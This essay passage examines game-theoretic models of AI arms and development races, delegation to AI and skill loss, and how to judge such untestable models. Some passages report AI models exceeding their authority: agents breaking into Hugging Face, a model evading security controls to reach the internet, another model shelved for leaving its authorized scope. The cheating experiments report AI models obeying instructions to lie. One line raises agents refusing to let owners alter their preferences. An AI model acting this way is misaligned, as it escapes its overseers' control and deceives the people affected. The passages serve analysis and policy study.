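The argument from speed is usually verbal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* illustrates it with a military leader who would rather accept a 10% chance of human extinction, from AI weapons that escape control, than a 99% chance of losing a war. These numbers can be turned into a game with a few more assumptions. Two equally strong armies each have a 50% chance of losing. An army under human control has a 99% chance of losing to an automated one. Each automated army separately brings a 10% risk of extinction. If defeat counts as −100 and extinction as −300, the first army can expect

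| | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps human control** | −50 | −119 |
| **Automates** | −31 | −98 |

Both armies automate, and both are worse off than if neither had. But if leaders regard extinction as more than about five times as bad as defeat, each army does better to keep human control, whatever its rival does. Such leaders would automate only if they underestimated the risk. If they believed it was 1% instead of 10%, they would automate even if they considered extinction almost 50 times as bad as defeat.

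### Work that nobody checks

Generals and company owners delegate deliberately. People can also hand over decisions little by little, by no longer checking what an AI tells them. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models people who either check AI output when mistakes would matter or accept it with hardly any checking. The model only ranks the results for each user:

skip checks while the other checks > both check > neither checks > check while the other does not

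This ranking makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose checking a piece of work takes effort worth 3 points and adds 4 points of benefit, which two colleagues share equally. If both check, each gains 4 − 3 = 1 point. Someone who checks alone loses 1, while the other gains 2. If 100 people share the benefit, the one who checks gets back only 0.04 points. Hila therefore expects cooperation to be harder in large groups. In small groups, where people may only need to agree on rules for disclosing AI use, he models the choice as an assurance game that they could settle by talking.

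Hila describes three states in which a society could settle. In "delegation lock-in", even careful users stop checking because they cannot keep up with everyone else. In a mixed outcome, enough people value accuracy or understanding to keep checking. In the third, institutions change the incentives through audits, penalties and rules on disclosing sources.

For lock-in, he adapts a formula by the economist Brian Arthur, who studied how inferior technologies can stay in use once most people have adopted them:

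value of delegating without checks = P(n)/C + r × n

Here n is the number of people who delegate without checks, P is the quality of their results, C is the effort they spend, and r is the benefit of working the same way as others. Quality falls once n is high enough, because errors spread and fewer people can spot them.

Hila gives no numbers, but invented ones show when lock-in occurs. Unchecked work takes 1 unit of effort, and its quality falls from 10 to 2 as the share n rises from 0 to 1. Checked work always has a quality of 9 but takes 3 units of effort, so it is worth 3 plus r × (1 − n).

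| | Value without checks | Value with checks |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0, nobody else delegates | 10 | 3 |
| r = 0, everyone else delegates | 2 | 3 |
| r = 2, nobody else delegates | 10 | 5 |
| r = 2, everyone else delegates | 4 | 3 |

When r is 0, some people return to checking as quality falls, and about one in eight keep doing it. When r is 2, everyone delegates and gets a payoff of 4, although they would each get 5 if everyone checked. Lock-in requires r to be greater than 1 in this example. A penalty of more than 1 for unchecked work would end it, so lock-in need not be permanent.

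Lock-in also depends on people being unable to tell checked from unchecked work. Hila thinks this is likely because AI can sound competent when it is wrong, and AI companies may profit more from seeming trustworthy than from making answers easy to verify. But a client who could see the difference might pay extra for checked work. Hila does not estimate r or any of the payoffs, so the model shows how lock-in could happen but not whether it will.

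### A threshold for losing skills

People who stop doing a task may also forget how to do it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two quantities between 0 and 1, human skill H and the share of tasks that people delegate, D:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at rate α on the tasks they still do themselves, and learn more easily if they already have some skill. A small constant ε (0.01) lets them start learning again when they have no skill left. They forget at rate β on the tasks they delegate. In the second equation, delegation grows if AI capability K exceeds human skill, and also because people copy each other.

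At the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03), a population with a skill of 0.8 becomes more skilled if it delegates 10% of its tasks and less skilled if it delegates 90%. The threshold is about 25%. Once skill declines, AI looks better by comparison, so people delegate more and lose skill faster.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with skill starting at about 0.8 and delegation at 10%. When K was below 0.80, people ended with a skill above 0.8. When K was 0.85 they ended at 0.59, and when it was 0.90 they ended at 0.16. They place the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill drops most steeply. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, after an ecological result in which a richer food supply can destabilize predator and prey populations.

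The equations contain no such threshold. For any K below 1 they have two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation, and the starting point determines which one people reach. The paper's supplement shows that a population starting with a skill of 0.95 and 2% delegation stays near full skill for every K below 1. With the baseline values and the simulation's starting point, however, the two equations alone lead to dependency once K is above about 0.75. The simulation's lower threshold therefore doesn't require the random fluctuations that Park and colleagues use to explain it. Because the threshold depends so heavily on people's initial skill, it cannot be a fixed property of AI.

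Nor does the calibration support a figure of 0.85. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate from one observation in each of four fields:

| Field | Observation | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Test scores 17% lower after 4 sessions with GPT-4 | 0.047 per session |
| Endoscopy | Detection rate 21% lower after 12 weeks with AI | 0.02 per week |
| Navigation | Estimated 30% decline over 36 months of GPS use | 0.01 per month |
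| Aviation | 38% of pilots failed basic awareness tasks | 0.002 per month |

Park and colleagues acknowledge that a model with one free parameter can always match one observation. Some of the observations are also indirect. The navigation figure comes from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory, and the aviation figure is the share of pilots who failed, used as if it were the average loss of skill.

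Their larger test uses the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, the international school assessment, between 2003 and 2022. It uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and three parameters explain 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. But this test takes delegation as given and uses only the first equation. The threshold comes from the feedback between the two equations, so even a perfect fit would not confirm that the threshold exists. School scores also fell for other reasons, including the pandemic, and the study cannot separate these from the effects of technology.

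The simulated threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the parameters. Park and colleagues also report that the threshold falls when AI covers more kinds of tasks, but neither equation has a term for the range of tasks. They measure K as AI's average score on four professional benchmarks relative to human experts, which gives GPT-4 a K of 0.86. A less favorable estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result lowers its K to 0.83, on the other side of the threshold. They call the threshold a hypothesis, and they have evidence that unused skills decline, but not yet that they collapse suddenly.

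The idea that regular practice protects skills is more plausible than any particular number. In the simulation with K at 0.9, doing 20% of tasks without AI raises people's remaining skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, but they still lose most of what they had. At 40% practice, they keep 0.528. People could also spend the time they save on other skills, but in an extended version of the model, this only helps until AI can do those as well.

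### When control cannot be taken back

Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their own equation gives a much shorter time, with skill rising from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 78 steps if everyone stopped using AI. The main text gives a similar figure, but the supplement gives about 2,000 steps from a skill of zero. That is too high, because recovery would take only 1,000 steps even if people kept learning at the slow pace of the first step, and in the model they learn faster as they improve. A population that delegates everything takes about 146 steps to fall from a skill of 0.8 to 0.01, which is longer than the 78-step recovery.

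Dependency in the model is hard to escape because nobody wants to stop delegating. As long as AI is available and people's skill is near zero, delegation rises toward 100% under the second equation. People could relearn the skill if a rule or a long breakdown forced them to practice. The loss is permanent only if ε is zero, because then nobody can relearn a skill that has disappeared. That assumption might suit a craft with no surviving teachers or records, but it is too strong for a skill that people can study from books or recordings.

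In the competitive models, a side can return to human control but may lose too much by doing so alone. In the example above, an army that took back control while its rival stayed automated would go from −98 to −119, but both would improve to −50 if they took back control together. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes that each country insist that its adversaries keep human control of their weapons, however little it trusts the people in charge. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce if an army could secretly switch its automation back on.

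All of these ways of returning to human control assume that people can still change the agent's instructions. In Fershtman and Judd's model, an owner writes the manager's contract and could later replace it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) asks whether AI agents would let people alter their preferences. If the agents refused, even two rivals who both wanted to return to human control might be unable to do so. The firmness that makes an agent's threats believable to a rival would then also hinder its owner from changing course.

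## Experiments and developers' conduct as checks on the game models

A laboratory game pays people real money for their choices, so it can test how people behave under given payoffs, but not whether AI developers or armies face those payoffs. If most participants defect in a prisoner's dilemma, that supports the model's account of how people respond to such a game, but the race to build AI might still be an assurance game. Developers' conduct is a response to the real payoffs, but outsiders do not know what those payoffs are.

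### A technology race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online. Each participant played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward 1 step, and unsafe development moved it 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race had nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize.

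A player who won or tied could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table gives a player's expected earnings over nine rounds if both players stick to one choice.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
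| Safe against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against an unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, matching the rival is the better choice, which makes the race an assurance game.

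Players can also switch during the race, which makes caution more attractive at 90%. A player who starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival finishes half a step behind. The loser runs no risk of a setback, so this player keeps about 17 units, more than the 7 that two unsafe players can each expect. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that starting safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium at 90%, while the equilibrium strategies at 60% start unsafe.

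In theory, then, people should have been much more careful at 90% than at 60%. Among the 340 people who finished the experiment, the two groups behaved almost identically, with average shares of unsafe choices that differed by about 3% of a standard deviation. Participants' taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered both hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common at 10%, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction. The researchers added the 10% group only after seeing the first results. In several race models, a worse disaster encourages restraint. People may respond to danger less than those models assume, even when the loss is entirely their own.

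Participants did respond to each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. Some of this increase may come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start, since the link shrinks by roughly half in an analysis that allows for lasting differences between pairs. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind was associated with more unsafe choices only among players who had just chosen safe development. Among those who had just chosen unsafe development, the leaders were slightly more reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns by exploring the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

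Participants matched their rivals' choices, which fits an assurance game and Han's earlier models of imitation. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices. Unsafe development paid more than twice as much per round as safe development whatever the rival did, so people might have chosen it even without a rival. The setback also affected only the player who caused it, whereas in most race models the danger falls on everyone.

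### Delegation with a shared loss

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied groups of six. Each person had 40 units and paid 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, everyone had a 90% chance of losing it. If everyone always pays 2, the group reaches the target exactly and each member keeps 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep only 4. Members are tempted to pay nothing because a free rider keeps all 40 if the others make up the difference.

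| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Agents that people chose from a list of five | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people programmed | 8 | 88% |
| People and agents together | 16 | 69% |

Groups of agents failed in 3 of 23 cases and groups of people in 4 of 12. With so few failures, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the agents' favor about one time in six if delegation made no difference. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers had not assigned people at random to play in person or through an agent.

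Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment because its owner cannot abandon the plan out of greed or disappointment with others. People wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than humans. In the programming version, the most common agents either paid 2 every round or paid more when the rest of the group paid too little. However, earnings were more unequal with agents.

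The same group later studied errors. In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) conclude that choosing a bad agent does less damage than making mistakes directly. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), they report that people program agents that solve the dilemma accurately but not precisely.

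This is encouraging for cooperation, but the game leaves out the reason for delegating in the models of Vickers and of Fershtman and Judd, where an owner gains because a rival sees the aggressive agent and backs down. In the collective-risk game, people chose their agents without seeing anyone else's, so a stubborn agent could not intimidate the other players.

### Delegation and dishonesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people could gain by cheating. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls in private, reported them and earned 1 cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time earned 60. The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a machine in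 one of three ways.

| How the reports were made | Share of honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported the rolls | About 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| The participant chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of asking for a lie explicitly. Someone who writes a rule has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a two, but someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to state the lie. A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results. About half of them delegated whichever method was offered, though the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people.

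Another study compared human and AI agents that received the same written instructions. People were not significantly more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask humans. But when the instructions called for full cheating, the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed, while about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though they were paid to comply. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The study tested models that have since been replaced, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its compliance rates may not hold for newer ones. The human refusals remain relevant to gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that officials and soldiers who can refuse an order limit what a government can do.

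The experiments on shared losses and on cheating point in different directions, which suggests that delegation's effect depends on the payoffs and on how people give instructions. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people delegated about 41% of their decisions when nobody could tell, and this hardly changed payoffs. In their review of social physics, Han and colleagues still list two open questions: how delegation affects cooperation and honesty, and how to connect short experiments to long-run change. None of these experiments had a competitor who gained an advantage by delegating first, so none tested a delegation race.

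### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy fits the race models well. The policy sets out which safeguards the company's AI needs as it becomes more capable, and earlier versions promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that version 3.0 dropped this promise and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

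In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a two-team race, the leader's caution likewise depends on the size of its lead. The new rule doesn't show which game Anthropic thinks it is in, because a developer has no reason to pause alone in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

From August, however, developers slowed down. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development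 outpacing human control?* It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that describes six weeks as "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

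These pauses count against the simplest race models, in which a developer never slows down voluntarily. Tan, for example, expected that small disasters would not deter racers, but OpenAI stopped twice after incidents that did limited damage. The pauses also provide some evidence for the assumption, shared by all the race models, that precautions slow a developer down. OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively. Anthropic warned investors in October that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. Companies may want to exaggerate how much their caution sets them back, but a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

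The delay may have hurt Anthropic only modestly. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which recovers some of the lost time. Tech Trenches reports that the company released two new models on November 9. Its share price rose on the day of the announcement, but the stock also joined a major index that day, which forces some funds to buy it.

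### Pledges that rivals matched

Amodei had called for a slower pace of development two months earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

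Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon matched that commitment, and that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Altman's reply is consistent with an assurance game, in which players match each other's restraint. But he matched the easiest step, and players in a prisoner's dilemma could also make a promise that requires little of them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

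Competitors would find it harder to agree to slow down because the agreement could count as collusion. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of its article. This suggests that OpenAI had some interest in mutual restraint, unless it mainly wanted to appear willing.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable, but Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A company that fears falling behind would accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to wait too, as Bueno de Mesquita suggested when he explained why developers ask for regulation. But a company that wanted to burden its competitors might propose the same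 law, and critics accuse Anthropic of that motive.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He offers this as his own experience, without figures. If safety attracts skilled staff, it can speed a developer up, which would change the payoffs in the race models by weakening the trade-off between safety and speed. Amodei also admits that a company influences its rivals most strongly when it leads the field, and that leading the field speeds up the race.

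### Three reasons to pause

A pause can fit an assurance game, but a developer might also pause to avoid accidents that would hurt its own business, or to avoid strict regulation. Suppose a pause costs a developer 10 because it loses some of its lead, and consider each motive separately:

- In an assurance game, a joint pause reduces the risk of a catastrophe, which is worth 30 to each developer, while a pause by only one achieves nothing. Pausing gains 20 if the rival also pauses and loses 10 if it does not.
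- With a private cost of accidents, a pause lowers the chance of an accident that would cost the developer 200 by 10 percentage points. That is worth 20, so pausing gains 10 whatever the rival does.
- With fear of regulation, a pause lowers the chance of a law that would cost the developer 100 by 15 points. Pausing gains 5 while lawmakers are considering such a law and loses 10 when they are not.

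| Reason to pause | Rival pauses, law under debate | Rival continues, law under debate | Rival continues, no law in prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| Private cost of accidents | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Fear of regulation | +5 | +5 | −10 |

If both developers pause while Congress is debating a law, all three explanations fit. A pause is more informative if it continues while a rival moves ahead. Anthropic's delay is fairly close to this case, because Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and November 18. A developer that would pause only alongside its rivals should have gone ahead with training, unless it hoped its example would persuade them later.

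The harm that accidents would do to the developer itself explains the delay better. One of the delay's main purposes was to protect the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, and their theft would hurt Anthropic directly. Such harm also explains why OpenAI would hold back a model that exceeded its authority, because customers would not want one. Fear of regulation remains a possible explanation in both cases, since politicians were discussing AI laws throughout the autumn.

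The motive matters because a developer's own losses from an accident can be much smaller than the public's. In the example, the developer pauses because it could lose 200. It would pause for just as long if the accident also cost everyone else 10,000, even though a much longer pause would then be justified.

Anthropic has said it will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress. A rival might release a much stronger model before then, while Anthropic's security still falls short of its own standard. If Anthropic then began training anyway, that would support the race models. If it kept waiting even after Congress had dropped the subject, a private cost of accidents would be the best explanation of the three. Outsiders can't apply this test yet because, as Tech Trenches points out, they have seen neither the original schedule nor a definition of "satisfied". Embedded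 evaluators could make the test possible by recording the standard in advance and reporting whether Anthropic had met it when training began.

### How much work Claude does

The available figures on delegation come from Anthropic's measurements of its own work. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

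A delegation race would produce this trend, but a company without competitors would also hand over work that AI did more cheaply. Suppose a programmer paid $100 an hour needs ten hours to write a piece of software. If Claude writes it at almost no cost and the programmer spends two hours checking it, the company saves about $800, whether or not it has rivals.

Competition may instead affect whether a company reviews the code Claude writes. If two hours of review cost $200 and prevent errors that would cost $300 on average, a company without rivals keeps the review. If the delay also lets a competitor take $150 of business, the review costs $350 in total, and the company drops it. Claude writes all the code in both cases, so researchers cannot tell from its share of the code whether competition is pushing the company to give up control.

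The amount of human review per change would be more informative, especially in the weeks after a rival's release. If developers spent less time reviewing each change after such releases while the error rate stayed the same or rose, competition would be a likely cause. If they spent less time only as errors became rarer, better AI would be enough to explain the decline.

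## How models gain or lose credibility without a direct test

Measuring how carefully a company reviews its code can test one link in a model of delegation, but not the model's conclusion about a whole society. Economists, biologists, climate researchers and nuclear strategists have had to judge models whose main conclusions they could not test, and they still disagree about how. Some of their disputes arise because people use the same model to support claims of very different strength.

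### Possible, conditional or likely

Someone could use the hammer factory model to support any of these claims:

- Competition can drive out human workers even if every owner wants to keep them.
- Competition will drive them out if customers care only about price and robots are cheaper.
- Most hammer makers will probably lose their jobs within ten years.

One consistent example is enough to show that an outcome is possible. The conditional claim needs a proof that the outcome follows from the assumptions. The claim about likelihood also needs evidence that the assumptions will hold, because

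P(outcome) = P(assumptions hold) × P(outcome if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(outcome if they fail)

A proof that an outcome follows from a model's assumptions sets the chance of the outcome to 100% if the assumptions hold. It doesn't establish how likely the assumptions are to hold, or how likely the outcome is if they don't. Two people can therefore accept the same proof and still disagree about how likely the outcome is. Suppose both think the outcome has a 10% chance if the assumptions fail. If one gives the assumptions a 30% chance of holding, the total chance of the outcome is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. If the other gives them an 80% chance, the total is 82%.

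Showing that an outcome is possible refutes any claim that the opposite must happen. Trammell, for example, used a single formula to show that an endless supply of machines does not by itself force the labor share to zero.

Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which describe how it did. Verreault-Julien argues in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (2018) that models can provide evidence for either kind. Çevik (2025) reports that the dominant view among philosophers who think economic models explain anything is that they mostly explain how something could happen. "Could" may mean that the world is able to produce the outcome, or only that we know too little to rule it out. A model of superhuman AI with invented parameters often supports only the second, weaker claim.

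### Imaginary cities and used cars

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), Robert Sugden, an economist who builds models, asks how an imaginary world can teach us about the real one. He examines two famous cases.

In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, only the seller knows how good a car is. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $6,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $3,000 to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $6,000. The same happens at every lower price, so no cars are sold. If sellers knew as little as buyers, the average car would be worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, and they would trade.

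Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation uses a board of 64 squares, with dimes and pennies on most of them. The player sets a rule for where a coin can stay, such as that at least a third of its neighbors must be of its own kind. The player moves each coin that breaks the rule to the nearest empty square where it would satisfy it, and repeats this until no coin breaks the rule. The coins usually end up in sharply separated areas, even though the rule allows mixed ones. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

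Neither model closely resembles a real market or city. Sugden argues that they describe imaginary places, not simplified versions of real ones. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia will expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces probably operate there. Sugden thinks we can reason the same way from Schelling's board to Cleveland, provided we can believe that a city like the board could exist. He compares such a model to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but behave as real people might.

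Sugden considers a model credible if its assumptions fit together and fit what we know about causes in the real world. He distrusts models in which people are highly rational in one respect and follow crude rules in another, because the modeler may have combined the pieces to get a particular result. Korinek and Suh's simulations have a mild version of this fault, because households respond to the return on capital but the speed of automation does not respond to wages.

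Sugden's two examples also have an advantage over models of AI risk, because they model outcomes that people have already observed. Real American cities are segregated, and the boundaries between their neighborhoods shift over time, as they do on Schelling's board. This similarity makes it reasonable to suspect the same cause. No country has yet lost control to its machines, so nobody can compare a model of disempowerment with a real case. Researchers have to reason from cause to effect, and part of the cause, such as machines that can do all essential work, is itself a forecast.

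A model that reproduces an observed pattern can still mislead about what caused it. American lenders and local governments kept Black families out of white neighborhoods for decades, which would have produced segregation even if nobody had minded mixed ones. Verreault-Julien (2023) argues in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* that a simple model may accurately represent both a cause and an effect and still offer only a possible explanation.

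### Whether assumptions have to be realistic

Milton Friedman thought economists worried too much about realistic assumptions. In the 1953 essay that contains his selection argument, he discusses the formula for how far an object falls in a given time in a vacuum. The formula works well for a metal ball dropped from a roof, even though the ball falls through air, but badly for a feather. We can find out which objects it fits only by dropping them and comparing the results with the prediction, not by measuring the air pressure. Friedman concluded that economic theories should also be judged by their predictions, and that the most useful ones often have wildly inaccurate assumptions because they explain a lot with very little.

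This is a good defense of a theory only if the theory has a record of correct predictions. An economy after full automation might behave like the ball or like the feather, and nobody has observed one yet. Friedman also wrote that a hypothesis has to specify the circumstances in which it works. Economists learn many of those circumstances from failed predictions, but nobody has been able to test the predictions of models of full automation.

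The finance professor Paul Pfleiderer objects to a common misuse of Friedman's view. In *Chameleons* (2020), he calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions are doubtful but people still apply its conclusions to the real economy without enough criticism. An earlier Spanish version, *Camaleones* (2014), begins with the joke about an economist on a desert island who proposes to open a can of soup by assuming a can opener.

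Pfleiderer accepts building a model just to see what follows from a set of assumptions, and calls the result a bookshelf model. Problems start when someone uses it to give advice. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) reprints a passage in which Pfleiderer imagines an economist, Q, whose model has the result X. People begin to write "Q shows that X" as shorthand for "X follows from Q's assumptions". Others then take X as a fact about the world. When a skeptic questions the assumptions, Q's supporters answer that all models are unrealistic, or that X deserves belief until data refute it.

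His examples come from banking. One is a paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz in which it is best for banks to fund themselves almost entirely with debt. Their model assumes that people will pay extra for safe, liquid claims such as deposits, and leaves out most of the reasons to fear bank debt, such as the cost of a bank failure. The result follows from these assumptions, but a regulator who relied on it would ignore the dangers that regulation is supposed to reduce.

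Pfleiderer also describes "theoretical cherry-picking", in which a modeler starts from the desired result and looks for assumptions that lead to it. Because a clever modeler can produce a very wide range of results this way, the existence of a model with a certain conclusion is almost no evidence for that conclusion. He recommends comparing a model's critical assumptions with what we already know before using it for advice. For example, we don't need a statistical test to reject a model of share prices in which every investor knows the future.

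A reply, *Chameleon models in economics*, argues that economists should test doubtful models instead of rejecting them in advance, and describes a method for testing them in macroeconomics. The argument has some force, since a filter based on what seems reasonable could reject a strange model that is right. But the reply recommends testing only where it is possible, and the long-run conclusions about AI can't be tested, so checking the assumptions is most of what researchers can do.

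Some results about AI could easily become chameleons. A lobbyist could cite Han and colleagues' finding that restricting unsafe development can reduce welfare, without mentioning that "welfare" means the developers' own payoffs. The wage chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is already partly a chameleon, because it shows only one of four simulated scenarios.

### What agreement between models is worth

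If several models with different assumptions lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion seems less likely to depend on any one assumption. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, made the classic case for this kind of robustness analysis. He thought that no model of a complicated living system could be general, realistic and precise at once, so biologists should study the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trust the results they share. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." For example, he used quite different models to reach the result that species in an uncertain environment tend to evolve broad niches.

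Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, asked why agreement between false models should be evidence of anything. If biologists knew that one of a set of models was true, any result common to all of them would have to be true. But biologists usually know that every model in the set is false in some respect, so the agreement may come from a false assumption that the models share.

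The objection is strongest when the models are not independent. Suppose a conclusion has even odds of being true, and each of three models gives the right answer four times out of five. If the models' errors are independent and all three support the conclusion, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If the models all rely on one doubtful assumption and are always right or wrong together, the odds rise only to 4 to 1, the same as with one model.

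*Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* points out that Levins did not offer robustness as a guarantee of truth. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) interprets his article mainly as a justification for using several idealized models to study populations. In *Strategies of model building in population genetics*, Plutynski (2006) also defends Levins against Orzack and Sober and extends his ideas to evolutionary genetics.

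Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni offered a more detailed defense in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). They separate assumptions that describe a causal mechanism from those that only make the mathematics manageable. For example, Paul Krugman explained why industry gathers in a few regions with a model in which part of every shipment melts in transit, like an iceberg. This was an unrealistic but easy way to make transport costly. Other economists later used ordinary transport costs and different formulas for demand, and industry still gathered in their models. Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that such work should make us more confident that the result comes from the causal mechanism rather than from simplifications like the melting.

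Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied in *Buyer Beware* (2011) that modelers never replace all of their convenient assumptions, and that the versions of a model have too much in common to count as independent evidence. They think robustness analysis is useful for finding hypotheses, which researchers then have to test in some other way.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Kuorikoski and colleagues do not claim that robustness can replace evidence for the mechanism itself. In the race models, more competitors usually mean more danger whether developers calculate their best move or copy whoever does best, so this result does not depend on developers being good at calculation. But agreement between the models cannot support an assumption they all share, such as the assumption that precautions slow a developer down.

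### How house prices misled many models at once

The US mortgage market before 2008 shows how much damage a shared assumption can do. In an exchange that the Cato Institute reprinted, an interviewer asked Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, about the worst case if house prices fell across the country. Bernanke did not accept the premise, saying, "We've never had a decline in house prices on a nationwide basis."

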